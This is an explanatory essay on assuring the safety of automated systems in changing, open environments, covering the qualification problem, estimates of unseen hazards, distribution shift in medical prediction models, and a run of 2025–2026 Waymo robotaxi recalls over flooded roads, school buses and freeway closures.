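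McCarthy illustrated the problem with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A solver suggests walking half a mile to a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter. When given the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak.

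McCarthy's proposed remedy, circumscription, allows a program to assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. This differs from ordinary logic, in which new facts never cancel a conclusion:

if A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q

Here A and B are sets of statements, q is a conclusion and ⊢ means "proves". With circumscription, a program can conclude from A that the boat will get across, then withdraw that conclusion if someone adds that the boat has a leak.

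In a river-crossing puzzle, people accept by convention that nothing exists beyond what the text mentions or implies. McCarthy noted that at a real river, the same assumption is only a conjecture. Driving on a street has no such convention, unlike chess, but drivers constantly rely on the conjecture anyway. Nobody checks the exhaust pipe for a potato before starting the engine, although a potato there could stop it from running. This is sensible because nobody has time to rule out everything.

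McCarthy argued that the number of qualifications needed would be impractical and implausible, though he did not prove that the list has no end. For an engineer who must release a system by a set date, an impractically long list is nearly as bad as an endless one.

### Conditions that do not exist yet

Even a list that was complete when engineers wrote it would become incomplete. Poddey and colleagues describe an open context as evolving, with new characteristics and interactions suddenly appearing, sometimes after a product is on sale. A list of road users written in 2010 would probably not have included rented electric scooters, because there were none on the streets to observe.

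This argument is the easiest to defend, but its practical importance depends on how fast the environment changes and how long the system stays in use. A company can ignore it when demonstrating a car for one afternoon, but not when its cars will be on the road for ten years.

### Rare events that add up

Engineers who cannot name the missing conditions may still be able to estimate how often a car will meet one of them. McCarthy doubted that probabilities would solve his problem, because people normally don't define a set of possibilities that includes a bridge or a sea monster, so neither has a probability. But estimating the total probability of all unseen conditions does not require anyone to name them.

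In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed why the number of kinds of surprise matters. He imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so its developers see about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the developers will see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, they will see about 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

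A distribution like the second one, with so many rare kinds of event that together they cannot be ignored, has a heavy tail. Koopman expects driving to have one, although in the 2018 slides he put a question mark after the term. If he is right, companies cannot make a car safe just by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that, with a heavy tail, developers may be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards, even when all their evidence about the known ones suggests that the car is ready.

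The developers in Koopman's example can find out which situation they are in by using the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Let n be the number of events on record and f₁ the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Then

P(the next event is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

If 500 kinds of event each appear exactly once in 100,000 records, the next event has about a 0.5% chance of being of a new kind. This estimate comes from treating each record in turn as the next event and checking whether its kind appears among the others. The kind is missing only when that record was its single appearance, which is true of 500 of the 100,000 records, or 0.5%.

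With 100 kinds of surprise, the developers would expect almost no kind to appear exactly once among their 1,000 surprises, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would appear exactly once, and the estimate would be 99%. The test mileage and the number of surprises are the same in both cases, but the developers can use the repeats to estimate how much remains unseen.

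The estimate assumes that the records are independent and come from the same distribution as the next event. Ten reports of one street party are not independent, and a summer of records from Phoenix is weak evidence about January in Boston. The estimate also assumes that people notice and record new kinds of event. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) proposes using the arrival rate of surprises to estimate how many unknowns remain, and it likewise requires that the developers are "really looking". The 0.5% is the chance of meeting any new kind of event, which may be harmless, such as an advertisement on a bus.

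The result also depends on what counts as a kind of event. If the people who sort the records use only "pedestrian" and "vehicle", no kind will appear exactly once and the estimate will be zero. If they also record the colour of every coat, nearly every record will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. A useful division separates events that the system would handle differently, but the engineers do not know enough about the system to make that division.

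Pal and colleagues extend the idea to kinds that have appeared too few times to learn from. Their "blind-spot mass" is the total probability of all kinds with fewer than τ records:

B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all kinds x with N(x) < τ

Here P(x) is the probability of kind x and N(x) is its number of records. With τ = 5, the researchers report a blind-spot mass of about 95% both for finely divided motion recordings and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. The definition is useful, but these figures are weak evidence about the world. They estimated each probability as N(x)/n, which leaves out unseen kinds by giving them a probability of zero. And with only 275 admissions sorted by detailed diagnosis, most diagnoses will almost certainly have fewer than five records.

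### Triggering conditions and ISO 21448

A rare condition causes harm only if it exposes a weakness in the system. Engineers call a condition that does this a triggering condition. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example. An automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian hidden between two of them is about to step into its path. The car stays in its lane, driving too fast to brake in time. Its weakness is that it cannot predict what hidden pedestrians will do, because nobody specified that parts of the street can be hidden from view and contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian being in a hidden area.

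Once engineers have identified a triggering condition, they can address it. In this case, they can add hidden areas to the car's model of the street and require the car to respond to people who might be in them. If the car uses learned components, they can also require the training data to include labelled hidden areas.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes one attempt to sort triggering conditions into five groups: environmental conditions such as weather and light, the road and the objects around it, interference with communications, other road users, and the car's own perception and manoeuvres. The last group supports the argument that relevance depends partly on the car, because nobody could identify the conditions in that group by studying only the street.

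ISO 21448, the standard for harm that systems cause without a fault, classifies scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. The scenario with the pedestrian between parked cars was unknown and unsafe until someone thought of it, and then it was known and unsafe. It becomes known and safe once engineers have changed the car and shown that the car slows down in time. Other scenarios are unknown but safe, because the car would handle them well. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard is original in explicitly addressing the unknown unsafe scenarios.

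*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard requires engineers to evaluate the risk of known unsafe scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Diagrams usually draw these two groups as areas whose size represents the number of scenarios, not their risk. A shrinking "unknown unsafe" area can therefore look like progress even if a company has identified a thousand low-risk scenarios and missed the one that kills people.

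Engineers also have to account for the dependence between triggering conditions and scenarios. Suppose 5% of a car's driving is past rows of parked vehicles, and a hidden pedestrian steps out once every 1,000 kilometres of driving overall. Parked vehicles hide most of these pedestrians, so this happens beside parked vehicles close to once every 1,000 kilometres. Treating the two as independent would give once every 20,000 kilometres, which understates the exposure almost twentyfold.

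In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) think that the standards need more than better lists of hazards. They argue that the industry's terminology focuses on reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards and assumes that a person supervises the vehicle. Without a driver, the range of safety concerns is much wider, especially in an open world.

### How drivers manage without a list

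People drive in open environments every day without a complete list of conditions. Koopman accepts that drivers eventually meet something entirely new and usually cope, if imperfectly. They know enough about how the world works to extrapolate from what they have seen. They also notice when something feels wrong and slow down to give themselves time to think.

This is a good reply to anyone who would keep cars off the road until the list is complete, but it is less reassuring for developers whose car lacks these abilities. Robotaxi companies currently rely on people for them, employing remote assistants whom a car can contact when it is unsure. For this to work, the car has to recognise that it needs help. The assistant then has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid mistakes that the car cannot correct. Koopman, writing after recent recalls of driverless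 cars, considers it a huge technical challenge for a car to recognise that it needs help, because learned components tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

### Covering types of situation

Another reply is that engineers need to cover only types of situation, not each dog that might run into the road. The PEGASUS project, which Burton describes in his post for the University of York, groups driving scenarios under use cases such as keeping in lane on a motorway. It describes each scenario in layers, with lists of features such as road types and weather conditions. The company Mobileye instead uses formal rules that constrain the path a car may take. Burton suggests combining the two approaches. A rule such as "keep enough distance to stop" applies to a lorry, a horse or an object that nobody has named, as long as the car's perception system detects that something is there.

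Grouping situations into types greatly weakens the combination argument. If the car treats brown and black dogs alike, engineers can leave out the colour and halve the number of cases. But they can safely put two situations into one type only if the system handles both in much the same way. The type "pedestrian crossing in the rain" includes people in grey coats and people in yellow ones, and the perception system that Koopman's team examined had trouble with those in yellow. Burton warns that engineers have to avoid infinitely detailed descriptions without missing key properties, or combinations of them, that greatly affect safety. For a learned component, nobody can be sure how much detail is enough until they have tested it.

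### Narrowing the operational design domain

Engineers can also restrict the environment. Burton recommends that they start with a limited set of scenarios they can handle with high confidence and expand the ODD as they gain evidence. A car that drives only on motorways, by day and in dry weather will meet fewer cyclists, children and snowdrifts than one that drives everywhere.

But a system can still meet conditions that its ODD excludes. SMIRK's ODD allows at most one pedestrian, which holds in the simulator because the developers control how many there are. On a real country road, a second person can walk out of a field. Even a narrow domain, such as dry motorways, can be open, since a ladder can fall off a van there. Nolte and colleagues treat defining an ODD as a way of recording assumptions about the open world, which engineers must check and update for as long as the system is in use.

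The car also has to recognise when it is leaving its domain. Each restriction adds something to measure, such as the light level, and Burton points out that the measuring equipment can itself fail. More restrictions also mean more occasions when the car must hand control back to a driver, which is risky. Suppose conditions fall outside the domain in one hour in 1,000, and a monitor detects 95% of those hours but gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. In 100,000 hours, the car would drive outside its domain undetected for five hours, and there would be about ten unnecessary handovers for every justified one. Engineers could reduce the false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the car's exits from its domain.

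### The part that belongs to machine learning

A car that ran only on hand-written rules would also face hidden pedestrians, strange combinations of circumstances and new kinds of vehicle. Nolte and colleagues argue that the open world creates problems for every automated driving system. They are partly responding to Koopman's remark that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the established process in which engineers refine requirements step by step and then test the system against them. In their view, the open context contributes heavily to breaking it. Nobody can foresee every situation at design time, so engineers can reduce the risk but never eliminate it.

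In the parked-car example from Nolte and colleagues, the engineers forgot that parts of a street can be hidden. This mistake would be just as dangerous in a hand-written planning program as in a neural network. Nolte and colleagues therefore recommend first analyzing what the car should do, without assuming any particular technology, so that engineers can derive requirements for sensors, code and training data from that analysis. They present this as a starting point, and their case study is hypothetical.

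They also describe the problems that remain specific to learning. Developers have to show that their datasets are sufficient, including the labels, the mix of classes and the coverage of possible inputs. They cannot inspect a large network's internal workings as they would a conventional design, and a slight change in the input can greatly change the output. Developers still need ways to relate a model's performance scores to the safety of the whole car.

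The distinction is useful for deciding who should fix what. If nobody included hidden areas in the specification, collecting more pictures of visible pedestrians will not help. But the distinction is not entirely clear, because a learned component can add to the list of conditions that matter. A reviewer can read the time-to-collision rule and see that its result depends only on distance and closing speed, but could not have learned from the parameters of the system Koopman's team tested that it mattered whether a person's coat was yellow.

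## How change over time makes old evidence expire

Even if engineers could list every condition on a city street, those conditions could become more or less common, and their effects could change. This problem is separate from openness because it undermines evidence that was sound when engineers collected it, while an unlisted condition leaves a gap from the start. For example, a detector that passed its tests in a dry year may fail more often in a wet one, even though rain was on the engineers' list. Closed environments can change too. In a fenced factory cell, a supplier might switch from cardboard crates to shiny plastic ones.

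Poddey and colleagues therefore reject the idea of validating a system once and for all. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ask developers to address separately whether a vehicle is trustworthy enough to deploy and whether it will stay so as its environment changes, threats evolve and parts fail.

### Three forms of distribution shift

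Let X be an input and Y its correct label or later outcome. Their joint probability splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a pedestrian detector receives more dark, wet images in autumn than in June, but what counts as a pedestrian doesn't change.

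In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses the example of a disease that becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same.

In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same. Suppose a city decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians. The images stay the same, but the correct label for some of them changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen when people define a class relative to some frame of reference.

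*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* also calls the difference between covariate shift and label shift subtle, and an example shows why. A test detects 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. If 100 people in 1,000 are ill, the test flags 90 of them and 90 healthy people, so a positive result is right half the time. If only 20 are ill, it flags 18 of them and 98 healthy people, so a positive result is right 16% of the time. The test and the symptoms are the same in both cases, but a positive result is weaker evidence of illness in the second because the disease is rarer.

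### A wetter year

Suppose a detector fails on one image in a million in dry weather and on one in a thousand in heavy rain. If r is the share of images taken in heavy rain, the overall failure rate is

F(r) = r × 0.001 + (1 − r) × 0.000001

When heavy rain makes up 1% of the images, the detector fails on about 1.1 images in 100,000. At 5%, it fails on about 5.1 in 100,000, even though its parameters haven't changed. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that means a failure about every 33 minutes instead of every two and a half hours.

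Even when only 1% of the driving is in rain, about 91% of the failures happen there. A road test that reports only the overall failure rate therefore mostly measures how much it rained during the test. Engineers can work out the new overall rate without more driving only if they recorded failures separately for each kind of weather.

This correction assumes that the failure rate within each kind of weather stays the same. If most of the extra rain falls at night, images taken in heavy rain are now darker on average than before, and the figure of one in a thousand is also out of date.

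### When a prediction changes what it predicts

A prediction about people can change what happens to them, whereas a rain forecast doesn't affect the weather. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the study of this effect in machine learning in 2020, and cites earlier results by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon from the 1950s. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the effect as a distribution shift in response to a model's deployment.

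In the notation of *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a model with parameters θ leads, once people use it, to a data distribution D(θ). The loss that matters is the average loss on that distribution, the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Before release, developers test a model on examples that each pair an input with its outcome. These examples come from an earlier distribution than the one the model encounters after release, so the tests don't measure how well it performs in use.

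*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 10% of a group would default at the lowest interest rate, and a predicted default rate of p raises the actual default rate to 0.10 + 0.5p. If the lender predicts 10%, 15% default. It retrains the model, predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. After more rounds, the prediction and the outcome both settle at 20%. The forecast is then correct, but twice as many people default as would have at the lowest interest rate.

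Accuracy of this kind can be nearly worthless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows with simple examples that predictions can match the outcome rates they cause and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a hospital model flags a patient as likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors treat her early and she recovers. In the records this looks like a false alarm, and a model retrained on many such records could learn to associate her warning signs with low risk. Similarly, if pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, more of them may step out in front of the cars, and the developers' old data on how often pedestrians do this will no longer apply.

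### Changes that the operator makes

Other changes come from the people who run the system. A company might fit its cars with a new camera, start service in a second city, or update the program that prepares images for the detector. With online learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its parameters while in use, the learned function changes without anyone releasing a new version.

The best-documented examples are medical. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), a laboratory switched to a different test kit in March 2023, and readings of one input, the blood enzyme LDH, drifted over the next 18 months. Researchers ran the model with and without a correction for the drift. By the end of the 18 months, the drift would have changed the predicted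 risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one point for about 1%. The effect was small, but the model itself had not changed, so inspecting its parameters would not reveal the cause.

Moving to new sites can have a larger effect. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography system found more cancers than the first human reader when tested on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. The researchers then ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. They found a distribution shift and concluded that the system's decision threshold needed recalibrating.

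*The impact of updated imaging software* compared breast cancer models on ultrasound data from original and updated software. Some models showed promise in handling the change, while others generalised poorly.

### Hospital models followed over several years

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used sepsis model began producing more alerts, probably disrupting care. This became the standard example of a model made outdated by events. More recent studies have followed models for longer and found more varied results.

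*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate whether a patient will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Its developers trained it on records from 2016, and the agency deployed it in January 2019. The researchers recalculated its scores for more than five million veterans each year and compared them with what happened next. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. The researchers estimate that there were 18,288 additional false positives over this period.

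Most of this decline occurred because the share of all veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0% over the same period, not because the model became worse at ranking patients. The score is a percentile, so about one veteran in ten gets a high score however many fall ill. If the model had kept identifying the same 48% of these deaths and admissions, the share of flags that were correct would still have fallen to about 14.4%. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, remained stable.

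Kolla and colleagues mention that quarantine measures may have reduced hospital admissions, which would lower the outcome rate. A veteran who was as ill as before but stayed at home would then count as a false positive. That would be concept drift, which the researchers did not measure. They also found no significant deterioration between the 2016 and 2018 scores, so a model does not necessarily get worse with age.

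Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four models for 18 to 24 months in one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time. Kopanitsa measured AUC and also calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. The calibration slope is b in

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A slope of 1 is ideal. With a at zero, a slope of 0.71 means that patients with a predicted risk of 80% have a real risk of about 73%, and those with a predicted 5% have about 11%.

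| What the model predicts | AUC before deployment | AUC after six months or more | Slope before deployment | Slope after six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Poor outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the intensive-care model's AUC fell by only 0.01, but its slope dropped to 0.88. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have noticed little, even though staff were responding to risk estimates that had become unreliable. The scan-based model's AUC fell further, by 0.03, in the same months.

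The decline was associated much more strongly with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran, than with changes in the patients' demographics. One author analysed four anonymised models at one organisation, so these associations do not establish how common the pattern is. They do show that a model's inputs can change even when the patients have hardly changed.

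The way developers train a model affects how well it performs as its training data get older. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared methods for predicting suicide risk from old records. The two methods that declined most lost more than 17% of their AUC when the training data were eight years older than the test data. The researchers' own method, which draws on several historical periods, kept an AUC of at least 0.862 even with training data ten years old. The models were tested on stored records and were not advising doctors.

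### What monitoring in the field can miss

Developers usually respond to change by monitoring a system after release. They cannot collect future data, so they check whether current data still match their assumptions. Poddey and colleagues call such checks assumption monitors. One might raise an alert when more than 1% of a detector's images show heavy rain, well before anyone is hurt.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that runs 17 of its own radiology algorithms more than 10,000 times a week. Staff noticed that the weekly number of runs had dropped to zero for two of the algorithms. One had stopped because somebody had renamed a series of scans, so the routing program no longer recognised them. The other had stopped because a change in the technical architecture had cut off its supply of images. Accuracy tests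 could not have caught either failure, because the algorithms had stopped running rather than made errors.

A count of runs cannot show whether an algorithm's results were wrong, so Cook and colleagues rely on people to find errors. For example, specialists who correct the outlines an algorithm draws on a scan can report its mistakes. A driverless car often has no such reviewer. If its detector misses a woman on the far pavement and nothing happens, the car's log contains no sign that she was there.

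Monitoring outcomes also means waiting for them. For the diagnostic model in Kopanitsa's study, confirmed diagnoses arrived two to eight weeks after the prediction. At its average rate of use, the model would have made between 7,000 and 10,000 more predictions in eight weeks. Missing inputs are visible at once, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that indirect monitoring can overlook changes that matter clinically. Concept drift is the clearest case, because P(X) stays the same and monitoring only the inputs can't detect the change.

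Rare harms are also hard to detect, especially when people no longer review every case. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals normally find errors by comparing radiologists' reports, and lose that check when AI reports alone. It suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. If the AI has missed something in one of every 1,000 such X-rays, a sample of 500 will contain no misses about 61% of the time.

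Poddey and colleagues accept that developers may discover an overlooked assumption only through a serious loss, which the developers' existing models will not explain. How well a component can recognise unfamiliar inputs while running is a separate question.

### What an update can undo

When monitoring reveals a problem, developers usually update the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography system, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version was better overall, and it gave the highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the older version.

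That gain of 47 is the difference between 58 cancers that newly received the top score and 11 that lost it. Of the 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a screening had missed or dismissed them, 90 received the top score from the older version and 89 from the newer one. But 23 of these cancers had gained the top score and 24 had lost it, and a hospital that compared only the totals would miss these changes. The newer version also gave the top score to 963 women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be free of cancer, up from 774.

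The study used stored images, so a lower score harmed no patients, but it shows why evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. Retraining a detector on more pictures of rain may also change the parameters it uses in sunshine, and the new version may handle a stretcher or a foam suit differently from the last one.

Engineers then have to decide which parts of the safety argument still hold. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* that the argument's claims be sorted into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change, with new evidence collected for the last two groups. They cite earlier findings that people mostly maintain such arguments by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors. Their demonstration, on an imagined nuclear inspection robot, covers only the design stage.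 If a detector were retrained, nearly every claim about its output would start out as uncertain, but the claim that the braking program divides distance by closing speed would remain valid.

A fixed test set can speed up part of this work. In a demonstration, *AEGIS*, a system for controlling changes to medical AI, tests every new version of a sepsis model on the same 4,067 patients. It rejects a version that detects fewer than 65% of sepsis cases and sends one just above that limit for clinical review. This catches a general decline, but an average can hide losses for some patients that are offset by gains for others, as in the mammography study. The test patients also become less like current ones each year, so the test set needs updating, and scores from before and after an update are not directly comparable.

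### Whether frequent retraining solves the problem

Old evidence matters little for some changes if developers keep replacing the model. For example, a company that retrains its detector every month on the latest images can keep up with some changes in the street. Kolla and colleagues recommend retraining after large, lasting shifts, such as the growth of remote appointments, and a simpler recalibration of the outputs after small, frequent ones.

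But retraining addresses only some causes. At the Mayo Clinic, the remedy for the renamed scans was to correct the routing rules. At Clalit, staff could correct the LDH readings without changing the model. Even a better veterans' model would still have flagged one patient in ten while fewer patients had the outcome. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore treats retraining as one option to consider after investigating the cause. It also puts in context a widely quoted finding by Vela and colleagues that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. This does not mean that 91% of medical models will deteriorate in use.

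Retraining can make matters worse. The lender in the earlier example retrained after every round, and each new model helped raise the default rate. A hospital that retrains on patients its model helped save has the same problem unless it accounts for the treatment. Using only recent data can also leave gaps. A company that keeps only the last three months of images will have no snow in its training data by September. Keeping older data helps, as the suicide-risk experiment suggests, but it also preserves labels that may no longer be right.

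Each new version also needs its own evidence. If engineers need three months to show that a detector is safe enough and the company replaces it every month, they will never finish assessing one version before the next arrives. They can shorten the work by reusing tests, but rare failures take a long time to show up in any version.

Retraining therefore works best when a change lasts longer than it takes to collect labels, train the model and test it. Developers have time to retrain a detector when a city gains a tram line, but if the roads flood for a weekend, they will be dry again before the new detector is ready.

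## Cases from operation: driverless cars and software agents

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo had no permanent remedy ready, but that day it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads with a high risk of flooding.

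These details come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Manufacturers must report a safety defect even if they have already fixed it, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so in a recall it usually sends them new software or restricts where they drive. The table lists seven of its recalls.

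| Recall | Vehicles | Events on record |
|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup truck, February 2024 | 444 | 2 collisions with the same truck |
| Chains and gates, May 2025 | 1,212 | At least 7 low-speed crashes |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 car in floodwater |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 entries |
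| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision |

The vehicle figures count the cars that ran the recalled software, so one event can lead to a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Press counts for November differ mainly because of rounding and dates. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for each recall, while other outlets give "over 4,400" or "nearly 4,500". It also separates the 11 lane entries Waymo reported into eight between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9.

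### Detecting water and driving into it

Waymo describes the defect as follows. On faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. A test that checked only whether the robotaxi could detect water would therefore have rated the April 20 encounter a success.

Waymo's engineers had foreseen flooding, since the software could already detect deep water, but its response was weak. Someone may have chosen slowing down as a compromise, because stopping in a 40 mph lane can cause a collision from behind and a shallow puddle does not justify that risk. In that case, the written requirement fell short of what people wanted. Alternatively, the requirement may have been to stop and the software did not meet it, but Waymo does not say which explanation is correct.

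The form's chronology begins on April 20 and omits an earlier incident. According to Traffic Technology Today, another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on April 4. That car may have been on a slower road, which the recall does not cover.

### Two aims at a school bus

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then set off again before the arm was back in. The explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) involves two parts of the software.

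Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. This feature had not caused the problem in earlier versions. In a release dated August 20, 2025, the company changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstacle to the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it out of the way.

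A stopped school bus is among the most foreseeable situations on an American street, and the rule for it can be stated in one sentence. But the software also had a second aim, and nobody had ensured that the school bus rule would always take priority. Waymo's remedy was to stop the software from putting the second aim first. The company attributes the failure to an interaction between a changed prediction method and a human-designed feature. It does not say whether the prediction method was learned from data, although such methods often are.

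July 2025 tests of the priority-vehicle feature would have been misleading about the cars in September, although Waymo reports no change to the feature itself.

Waymo finished installing the new software on November 17, 2025, but violations continued. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentioned at least five later ones. A year after the fix, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed. Reuters reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, published by The Straits Times, that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy. Waymo's explanation may therefore be right for the events it analysed but leave out other ways the cars can fail. In the incident that prompted NHTSA's first investigation, for example, the layout was awkward because the car came out of a side street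 to the right of the bus and crossed in front of it.

### Cones, ramp signs and a rolling roadblock

Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway closures from April to November 2026, and the company changed its software or operations several times in that period. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first part. On April 11, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo also mentions "other events", so these 13 cases are a minimum.

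Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it states that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These two explanations call for different fixes, because better images of cones will not help a car that sees the cones and drives between them to get away from a lorry. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* summarised both groups of events as a failure to recognise closures and construction zones, which is more definite than Waymo's report to NHTSA. Waymo kept the "and/or" when it amended the report on July 2, two weeks after submitting the first version.

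The remedy addressed both explanations. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote staff help more. It began returning to freeways on June 25.

The entries resumed in the autumn. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, eight cars failed to correctly recognise lanes closed off by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. On November 6, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate so that they would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to the Reuters report *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents* on Boursorama. The restriction depended on knowing where lanes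 were closed, and the three entries suggest that Waymo did not always know. Wilkins (2026) calls the November 6 change a software update in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, but the wording Reuters quotes refers to the approved scope of operation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Its spokesman cited the cars' repeated entries into zones where people were working and compared the latest ones with those of May 18 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, The Straits Times). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) adds that the department saw a hazard despite the earlier corrective actions. Waymo then also stopped using freeways in other states.

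The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo may return to California's freeways only after showing that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Since the order also forbids driverless testing there, Waymo has to gather much of that evidence elsewhere, for example on closed courses.

The mention of emergency vehicles refers to an incident on November 6. Highway patrol officers on Highway 280 were conducting a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across every lane with its lights on to hold traffic back. A Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that he had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. The first time he encountered one, he was confused, but he slowed down and stayed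 behind the police. A developer who thought to ask the highway patrol could have learned about traffic breaks, which are routine for them.

### An officer behind passing cars

The other November recall concerns a collision on May 8. A police officer was directing traffic by hand at a junction and signalled a Waymo to stop. The car recognised the signal and stopped before the line. While it waited, crossing vehicles hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked empty, the car set off without a signal to go and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

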